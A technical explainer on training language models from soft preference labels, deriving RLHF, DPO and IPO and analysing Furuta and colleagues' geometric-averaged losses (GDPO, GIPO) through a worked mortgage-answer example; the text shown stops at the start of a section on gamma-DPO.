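# Geometric averaging for soft preference labels in language-model alignment

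## Preference training and soft labels

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers and developers adjust a language model to produce more of what the raters favoured. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. A binary preference label, the usual record of a comparison, shows only which answer the rater preferred. A soft preference label keeps some of the disagreement between raters by recording the probability, for instance 0.7, that a rater would prefer the first answer.

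To train on soft labels, Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, proposed replacing each answer's likelihood in the training loss with a weighted geometric average of both answers' likelihoods. Closely contested pairs then change the model less than clear-cut ones. Their proposal modifies an existing method, and most of what follows explains that method.

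The running example in this report is the prompt "Explain what a mortgage is", for which a model has produced two answers. Answer $y_1$ is three plain sentences. Answer $y_2$ is a page long and includes a worked repayment schedule. Ten raters read both, and seven prefer the short answer while three prefer the long one. Perhaps none of them is mistaken, since some people want a definition and others want the arithmetic.

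### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train a model from comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

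Alignment starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate contractors' good answers to prompts. InstructGPT's training set for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. Developers then freeze one copy of the resulting model as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and continue training another copy, the policy $\pi_\theta$. Both models assign a likelihood $\pi(y \mid x)$ to any answer $y$ given a prompt $x$.

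Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, so that a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. To get from pairs to numbers they needed an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ is

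$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. In this report $p^*$ is the true preference probability, the share of the whole population of raters who would prefer the first answer. If that share is 0.7 for the mortgage pair, the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Only the gap matters: adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing.

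Developers fit the reward model $r_\phi$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ is the loser. This is logistic regression, with the difference in rewards as the log odds that a rater picks the winner.

In the last stage the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

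$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

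*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that drifts far from that data can get high scores for answers nobody would like. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-reward answers. The drawback of the whole procedure is that it involves several models and constant sampling of new text during training.

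### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective's closed-form solution.

Fix a single prompt $x$ and, for now, leave it out of the notation. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both parts of the objective fit under one expectation:

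$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ puts everything into one logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator, summed over all possible answers, doesn't equal 1, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum,

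$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

fixes that and leaves behind a term $-\log Z$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$ and so has no bearing on the minimum. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the normalised denominator:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. With the mortgage pair's reward gap of 0.85 and $\beta = 1$, the odds of the short answer against the long one rise by a factor of 7/3. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800.

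Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But the equation also runs the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

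$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this rewriting loses no generality. Two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and every family of such functions contains one that is purely a log-ratio of this kind.

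What remains is to put the policy in training where $\pi^*$ stands. With the prompt written back in, the quantity inside the logistic function is the margin,

$$h_\theta(x, y_1, y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss is the same logistic loss as before, with the margin in place of the reward difference and $y_1$ as the winner:

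$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(h_\theta(x,y_1,y_2))\big].$$

(Usage varies a little. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for one, keeps the coefficient outside and applies the name "DPO margin" to the bare difference of log-ratios.)

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and $\sigma(h)$, the preference probability that the policy implies, is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the likelihood of the short mortgage answer and halves that of the long one. The difference in log-ratios is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.14 and the implied probability rises to 0.53. Reaching 0.7 takes the factor of 4,800 from above. An answer's likelihood is a product over all its tokens (the word fragments in which a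 model writes), so small changes to each token can produce a factor this large. If the short answer had 100 tokens and the long answer's likelihood stayed the same, each token would need to become about 9% more likely on average.

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-h_\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

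Each training step raises the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's, with weight $\sigma(-h_\theta)$. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.3 when the margin $h_\theta$ reaches 0.85, and 0.1 when it reaches 2.2. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on a difference, the winner's own likelihood can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF.

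Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs gathered in advance, whereas in online reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers as it trains. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes in 2024 typically ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning; large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025, and many 2026 recipes train specialist models and merge them into one. Lambert still finds DPO in recent models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, and thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

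### What a majority label discards

The DPO loss does not account for how many raters preferred $y_1$. If a developer collects ten votes on the mortgage pair and keeps only the majority's choice, the training example is labeled "short answer better", just as it would be if all ten raters had agreed.

| Votes for $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Binary label | Share preferring $y_1$ | Reward gap under Bradley-Terry |
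|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | $y_1$ better | 1.0 | unbounded |
| 9 to 1 | $y_1$ better | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 7 to 3 | $y_1$ better | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 6 to 4 | $y_1$ better | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 5 to 5 | no majority | 0.5 | 0 |

The top four rows give DPO the same label, so for the same pair of answers they produce the same loss and gradient. This works well enough for the unanimous pair, since no finite reward gap makes a preference certain, but it is a poor fit for the 6-to-4 pair. If the votes mirror the population, a margin of 0.41 would describe the raters correctly, but the weight $\sigma(-h_\theta)$ is still 0.4 there, so DPO keeps widening the margin. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this equal treatment of every pair among DPO's weaknesses, given that richer labels than binary ones exist.

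Information about how the raters split is lost when their votes are counted to produce a single label, before DPO training begins. A developer could preserve it by using all ten votes as separate examples, three of which would favor the other answer, but ten votes per comparison are rarely available in practice. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons because of cost. If 70% of the population prefers the short answer, a single rater chosen at random has a 30% chance of choosing the other one, and the resulting label doesn't show that this is the minority preference.

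The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, the split would be roughly 84 to 16, because two random raters would then agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. Real data surely mix near-unanimous pairs with near-even ones. Two raters agree 58% of the time on a 70-to-30 pair like the mortgage example, so it is more contested than the contractors' average but probably not unusual. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72% accuracy, about the same as the contractors' rate of agreement, and the choices of raters in the held-out group with 70% accuracy.

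### Soft labels

Furuta and colleagues define a soft preference label $\hat p$ as an estimate of the true preference probability $p^*$. With $M$ raters, each casting a vote $l_i$ that is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, the estimate is the arithmetic mean of the votes:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} l_i \;\approx\; p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

For the mortgage pair, $\hat p = 0.7$. By convention the first answer is the favoured one, so $\hat p$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and a threshold can recover the binary label. The votes are combined with a plain average. The "geometric" in geometric averaging refers to what Furuta and colleagues later do with the answers' likelihoods. A developer can also obtain $\hat p$ without votes by having a judge model score the two answers, as Furuta and colleagues did in their experiments.

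With ten raters, the observed share $\hat p$ can differ substantially from the true share $p^*$. A 7-to-3 vote is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true share from about 0.40 to 0.89, which includes an even split and a small majority for the long answer.

When the same votes decide both the order and the label, putting the favoured answer first biases the label upward. If the population is evenly divided on a pair and ten raters vote, one answer will usually get more votes by chance. That answer becomes $y_1$, and its share of the votes becomes the label. Averaged over many such pairs, $\hat p$ is about 0.62, although the true value is 0.5. More raters reduce the bias, but some of it remains in any method that treats $\hat p$ as a measure of agreement.

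A soft label also records only the size of a minority, not who the three dissenters are or whether they are the same people from one prompt to the next. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of that group's members might deserve more weight than an average gives them.

Researchers have taken four broad approaches to disagreement among raters. The first is to scale the update, as geometric averaging does. It multiplies the mortgage pair's margin by 0.4, so the pair still favours the short answer but affects the update less, and an evenly split pair has no effect. Conservative DPO (cDPO) instead fits the probability, and its loss for this pair is lowest when the policy's implied preference is 0.7. Other methods correct the label, assuming that some recorded preferences are errors and that one can estimate how often they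 occur. The last approach models raters separately instead of pooling them, so that those who want the repayment schedule can have it. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested a version of this in which developers could condition models on the preferences of particular groups.

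## Geometric averaging: scaling each update by agreement

DPO's loss contains the likelihoods of the winning and losing answers. Furuta and colleagues keep the loss but replace each likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both. The average that replaces the winner's likelihood gives more weight to the favoured answer, and the one that replaces the loser's reverses the weights. If every rater preferred the same answer, each average contains only one answer's likelihood and the loss is ordinary DPO. If the raters split evenly, the two averages are identical and the policy learns nothing from the pair. In general, the substitution multiplies the margin by the agreement factor $2\hat p - 1$.

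### Averaging the likelihoods

The blend is a weighted geometric average, which means raising each likelihood to a power and multiplying the results. For a pair with soft label $\hat p$, and with the prompt left out of the notation, the averaged likelihoods of the winner and the loser are

$$\bar\pi_w = \frac{\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}}{Z_w}, \qquad \bar\pi_l = \frac{\pi(y_2)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_1)^{1-\hat p}}{Z_l}.$$

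The raters' votes enter only through the exponent $\hat p$. (A geometric mean of the votes themselves would be useless, since a single dissenting vote of 0 would make the whole product 0.)

The log of a weighted geometric average of likelihoods is a weighted average of log-likelihoods. Suppose the model gives the short mortgage answer a log-likelihood of −150 and the page-long one −600. With $\hat p = 0.7$, the averaged winner has a log-likelihood of $0.7 \times (-150) + 0.3 \times (-600) = -285$, and the averaged loser has −465. Averaging therefore multiplies the gap between them by $2\hat p - 1 = 0.4$, reducing it from 450 to 180.

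An arithmetic average wouldn't work here. The long answer's likelihood is smaller than the short one's by a factor of $e^{450}$, so adding 30% of it to 70% of the short one's changes nothing measurable. The averaged winner would be 7/3 times as likely as the averaged loser under both the policy and the reference model, almost regardless of what the policy learned, so the loss would be nearly flat.

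The normalisers $Z_w$ and $Z_l$ are there to make the averages behave as probabilities. Each is a sum of the same kind of product over the possible pairs of answers to a prompt and their labels. Furuta and colleagues say that precise estimates of these sums are hard to get by sampling, so they treat them as constants and ignore them, which they describe as a common assumption in deep reinforcement learning. The derivation of DPO also ran into an intractable sum, but that one cancelled exactly. Here a term is left over in the margin,

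$$\beta \log \frac{Z_{\text{ref},w}\, Z_{\theta,l}}{Z_{\theta,w}\, Z_{\text{ref},l}},$$

which is zero when training starts, because the policy and the reference model are still the same, and can drift from zero afterwards. Furuta and colleagues give no estimate of how large it becomes. So the averaging is probably best taken as the motivation for the loss, with the loss itself to be judged on how it behaves.

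Without the normalisers, the algebra is short. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two answers' log-ratios of policy to reference likelihood. Putting the averages into both models changes the winner's log-ratio to $\hat p\, a_1 + (1-\hat p)\, a_2$ and the loser's to $(1-\hat p)\, a_1 + \hat p\, a_2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$(2\hat p - 1)(a_1 - a_2),$$

and since the DPO margin is $h_\theta = \beta(a_1 - a_2)$, the loss of geometric DPO (GDPO) is

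$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,\hat p)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\, h_\theta(x,y_1,y_2)\big)\big].$$

In code, this is one extra multiplication. The order of the answers doesn't matter, because swapping them flips the sign of both $h_\theta$ and $2\hat p - 1$, leaving the product the same. When there is only one vote per pair, $\hat p$ is always 1, so GDPO differs from DPO only if there are several votes or some other source of probabilities.

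### What a training step does

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(c h)$ with respect to $h$ is $-c\,\sigma(-c h)$. With $c = 2\hat p - 1$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p - 1)\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p - 1)\, h_\theta\big)\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

The update has the same direction as in DPO but a different gradient factor, the number that multiplies that direction. In DPO, this factor is $\sigma(-h_\theta)$.

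Partway through training, a pair might have log-ratios of +2 for the favoured answer and −3 for the other, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\hat p = 0.7$. The DPO margin is $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$. Geometric averaging turns the log-ratios into $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-3) = 0.5$ and $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times (-3) = -1.5$. These differ by 2, so the scaled margin is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$. The GDPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6) = 0.437$, compared with 0.201 for DPO. The gradient factor is $0.4 \times \sigma(-0.6) = 0.142$, compared with 0.182 for DPO.

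So the loss more than doubles while the update shrinks by about a fifth. The update shrinks less than an agreement factor of 0.4 might suggest because $2\hat p - 1$ appears in the gradient twice. Outside the logistic function it makes the update smaller, but inside it also scales down the policy's margin between the two responses, which keeps the update from fading as quickly as that margin grows. Multiplying the DPO loss for this pair by 0.4 would give a gradient factor of $0.4 \times 0.182 = 0.073$, half of GDPO's.

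How the two effects balance depends on the margin:

| Label $\hat p$ | Agreement factor | Loss at $h = 1.5$ | Gradient factor at $h = 0$ | At $h = 1.5$ | At $h = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (same as DPO) | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.263 | 0.400 | 0.185 | 0.031 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.437 | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.621 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

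At the start of training, the gradient factor is exactly proportional to agreement. Furuta and colleagues emphasise this behaviour, in which a pair with a label of 0.95 counts for nearly as much as it would in DPO and a pair with a label of 0.55 counts for very little. As the margin grows, the order reverses. By a margin of 1.5, a 9-to-1 pair already gets a slightly larger factor than a unanimous one. A 7-to-3 pair overtakes a unanimous one at a margin of about 1.9, and by a margin of 4 its factor is nearly four times as large. "Scaling each update by agreement" therefore accurately describes early training but is less accurate for pairs the policy has already separated widely. In practice, contested pairs will usually have smaller margins than clear ones because their margins grow more slowly at first, so the reversal in the last column may matter less than it appears to.

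When the two answers in a pair are equally preferred ($\hat p = 0.5$), the scaled margin is zero whatever the policy does, so the loss is constant at $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$ and its gradient is zero. In the abstract of *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues write that "the loss would approach zero" as the answers come closer to being equally preferred, but it is the scale of the gradients that approaches zero, as in the paper's slides. The difference is mostly harmless, but it affects how to read a training curve, because a dataset full of contested pairs will show a high average loss that barely falls, even when training is working as designed.

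A pair also has to have a label of exactly 0.5 to contribute no update. Ten raters from an evenly divided population split 5 to 5 only about a quarter of the time, and on the other pairs the policy moves slightly towards whichever answer got more votes. These updates should partly cancel across many pairs, since chance favours neither kind of answer, but they still add noise that a perfectly measured $p^*$ would remove.

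### Why a larger β

Multiplying every margin by a number below 1 has a side effect: on average, it weakens training. Furuta and colleagues describe this as using a smaller coefficient,

$$\beta' = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[2\hat p - 1] < \beta.$$

If the labels in a dataset average 0.8, then $\beta'$ is $0.6\beta$. The researchers worry that needlessly small gradients could leave the policy stuck at a mediocre solution, and they want to maintain or even amplify the updates from pairs with reliable labels, so they raise $\beta$. They trained DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and GDPO with $\beta = 0.3$ on Anthropic Helpful and Harmless (two datasets of conversations) and Plasma Plan (a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film). On Reddit TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, they used 0.5 for both.

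They call the effect of the larger value "implicit filtering", and the starting gradients show what they mean. The push on a pair's log-ratios when training begins is $\beta(2\hat p - 1)/2$ in GDPO and $\beta/2$ in DPO. With their two settings:

| Label $\hat p$ | GDPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 1.2 |
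| 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.3 |

GDPO's initial update is stronger than DPO's when the label is above two thirds and weaker when it is below. GDPO drops a pair entirely only if its label is exactly 0.5, so it acts as a soft filter. The 7-to-3 mortgage pair gets a slightly stronger initial update than it would in DPO, and GDPO plays it down only relative to pairs with more agreement.

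A larger β amplifies the update, but it also makes the margin grow faster for the same change in the policy, so the logistic function flattens sooner. For a unanimous pair whose log-ratios already differ by 10, $\beta = 0.3$ gives a margin of 3 and a push of $0.3 \times \sigma(-3) = 0.014$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1 and the push is 0.027, about twice as strong. Here β plays its original role of keeping the policy close to the reference model. GDPO with the larger β therefore moves quickly on clear pairs at first, but its updates on them shrink earlier than those of DPO with the smaller β.

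Most of the comparisons between GDPO and DPO therefore change both the weighting of pairs and the value of β. The results on text quality include a sweep over β, which is the natural way to separate the two.

### A separate temperature for each pair

DPO came from a specific problem, with one reward function, one KL coefficient and raters who choose as the Bradley-Terry model supposes. GDPO has no such origin. To see what it does assume, treat the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the event "the rater picked $y_1$". Writing $r(y)$ for β times an answer's log-ratio, the implied probability of that event is

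$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{T}\right), \qquad T = \frac{1}{2\hat p - 1}.$$

This is a Bradley-Terry model with a temperature $T$ for each pair. At a higher temperature, the same difference in reward has less influence on the choice. The temperature is 1 for a unanimous pair, 2.5 for the mortgage pair and 10 for a pair with $\hat p = 0.55$. For an evenly split pair it is infinite, so both responses are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their rewards.

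The temperature can't be absorbed into the reward function to recover ordinary RLHF once a prompt has three answers. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and Bradley-Terry holds, then about 84% prefer A to C. The agreement factors for these pairs are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.69. If the policy's margins are 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, the margin between A and C must be 2, because margins are differences of log-ratios and therefore add up. The scaled margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.38. The first two sum to 0.8 rather than 1.38, so no reward function has these scaled margins as its differences, even though the population in this example follows Bradley-Terry perfectly.

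The factor cannot go into the KL coefficient either. The KL penalty in RLHF has one coefficient and applies to the policy's whole distribution of answers to a prompt. A coefficient of $\beta(2\hat p - 1)$ would need one value when answer A is compared with B and another when A is compared with C. So GDPO does not solve any single KL-regularised reward problem with ordinary Bradley-Terry raters, the way DPO solves the RLHF problem.

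That leaves the temperature as a property of the raters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats the β in ordinary DPO as a ratio of two quantities, the strength of the KL penalty and the noise in people's choices. The DPO loss depends only on this ratio, so a good fit to the data cannot determine either quantity by itself. In those terms, GDPO keeps the KL penalty fixed and assumes that contested pairs come from noisier choices.

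This is a bit strange as a model of raters. A temperature should describe how hard a comparison is, which one could in principle know before anyone votes, but GDPO calculates it from the votes. A standard Bradley-Terry model explains the 7-to-3 split by a reward gap of 0.85. GDPO uses the split to set the temperature, so the rewards only need to account for the short answer winning, which doesn't imply any particular gap. cDPO, by contrast, aims for the gap that matches the label. It seems more accurate to treat $2\hat p - 1$ as a weighting rule that a developer chooses than as a claim about how people decide.

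None of this ties the factor to DPO. Someone who prefers the older pipeline can put it into the loss of a reward model,

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2))\big),$$

and then train the policy with reinforcement learning and the usual KL penalty. The second stage is then a standard KL-regularised problem, and the unusual assumption sits entirely in how the first stage fits the reward. Furuta and colleagues did a small version of this themselves. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, they fitted a reward model with the GDPO loss on 500,000 training examples and then computed the best policy from the learned reward with a closed-form formula.

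Other methods also replace the single scale. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) criticises Bradley-Terry reward models for tying the log odds of a preference to the reward difference in the same linear way for every pair. It gives each pair its own scaling parameter, which an optimisation procedure finds during reward-model training without vote counts. The parameter affects how the reward function learns and is not meant to calibrate the preference probabilities. *SP^2DPO* (2026) modifies DPO directly, replacing the single β with a schedule that has a value for each pair. GDPO also scales each pair separately, but it sets the scale by applying a fixed formula to the label.

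### The version for IPO

Furuta and colleagues also apply geometric averaging to two methods related to DPO. ROPO is a loss for noisy labels, and its geometric version (GROPO) multiplies the margin in the same way. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is harder to adapt because its loss has a target.

IPO comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They begin with a general objective,

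$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x))\big] - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from whichever model wrote the training answers, $\tau$ has the role that β has in RLHF, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. If $\Psi$ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

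Log odds are a peculiar thing to maximise because raising a preference from 99% to 99.33% adds as much (0.41) as raising it from 50% to 60%. They also have no upper limit. When every rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero however large the KL penalty's weight $\tau$ is. The penalty therefore no longer constrains the policy exactly where preferences look most certain. With few votes per pair, preferences will often look more certain than they are. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that a handful of labels record as unanimous. They think standard RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model underfits such data and never reaches infinite rewards, a protection DPO loses by skipping the reward model.

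Their fix is to let $\Psi$ be the identity, so that the policy maximises the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, without any coefficient. Under the best policy, $\Delta$ for a pair equals $1/\tau$ times the difference between the two answers' average chances of being preferred. To learn this from individual comparisons, Azar and colleagues use each pair twice, once with the winner first and a target of $1/\tau$, and once with the loser first and a target of zero. The average of the two squared errors is, apart from a constant,

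$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The IPO loss is lowest at a finite margin, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. In the simplest case, there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and everybody prefers the first. DPO then pushes the first answer's probability to 1 for any $\tau$, while IPO takes it to $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$.

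Furuta and colleagues write the loss as $\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, which looks the same as Azar's, but their $h_\theta$ includes a factor of β that Azar's lacks. The target for the bare difference $\Delta$ is therefore $1/(2\beta)$ in Azar's version and $1/(2\beta^2)$ in Furuta's. The two agree at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ they are 5 and 50, so copying a value of β from one paper to the other can change the target substantially. The rest of this section uses Furuta's form.

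The conservative version, cIPO, mixes the IPO loss with its label-flipped counterpart in proportions $\hat p$ and $1 - \hat p$, just as cDPO does with the DPO loss. For a squared error the mixture simplifies, apart from a constant, to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cIPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{2\hat p - 1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The agreement factor also multiplies the target. The more raters disagree, the closer the target is to zero. For an evenly split pair it is zero, so the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference model's relative odds for the two answers.

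For the geometric version, the recipe that worked for DPO is to replace $h_\theta$ with $(2\hat p - 1)h_\theta$. If one does only that to IPO, the result is

$$\left((2\hat p - 1)h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = (2\hat p - 1)^2\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta(2\hat p - 1)}\right)^2.$$

The weight in front does what one would hope, but the target now grows as agreement falls. At $\beta = 1$ it is 0.5 for a unanimous pair, 1.25 for a 7-to-3 pair and 5 for a pair with a label of 0.55. The policy would have to separate the answers most widely where people are closest to indifferent. The loss that Furuta and colleagues publish under the name GIPO doesn't have this problem:

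$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GIPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p - 1)^2\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

To get there, one has to multiply the target by $2\hat p - 1$ too, as cIPO does, and then take the common factor outside the square. Furuta and colleagues present GIPO as the outcome of replacing the likelihoods and don't mention this extra step. Their list of gradient factors is also inconsistent with this step, because the GIPO entry has the scaled margin inside the bracket, which corresponds to the target that grows.

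The table below compares the versions for the mortgage pair at $\beta = 1$. The last column gives the size of the loss's derivative with respect to $h$ at the start of training.

| Loss | Weight | Target for $h$ | Derivative at $h = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| cIPO | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| IPO with only the margin scaled | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| GIPO as published | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

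GIPO is thus a reweighting of IPO. Every pair with a label above 0.5 has the same target, and the label sets only the pair's weight, which matters when the policy lacks the capacity to fit every pair. In GDPO, the agreement factor also changes how quickly the update fades. GIPO squares this factor, so it downweights contested pairs more at the start of training. A 7-to-3 pair gets 16% of the weight of a unanimous one, compared with 40% in GDPO.

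Furuta and colleagues halved β for GIPO, from the 1.0 they used for IPO and cIPO to 0.5 on three datasets, and from 0.1 to 0.05 on Plasma Plan. They reasoned that the gradient of IPO grows as β gets smaller, so a smaller β makes up for the shrinking effect of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. This holds for the gradient as they print it, but differentiating their printed loss gives one more factor of β, which makes the initial push on the log-ratios the same for every β. Under that loss, halving β quadruples the target, meaning the log-ratio difference at which a pair's loss is lowest. In Azar's form, halving β doubles the target. Either way, GIPO had a more distant target than the IPO and cIPO runs it was compared with, so its results reflect that change as well as the reweighting.

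### Adjusting each pair from the model's own margin

Geometric averaging needs a soft label for every pair. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, also want clear pairs to count for more than ambiguous ones, but they work with binary labels and take the measure of clarity from the policy. Their method for DPO, γ-DPO, subtracts a number from each margin where GDPO multiplies:

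$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(h_\theta - \gamma_i)\big].$$

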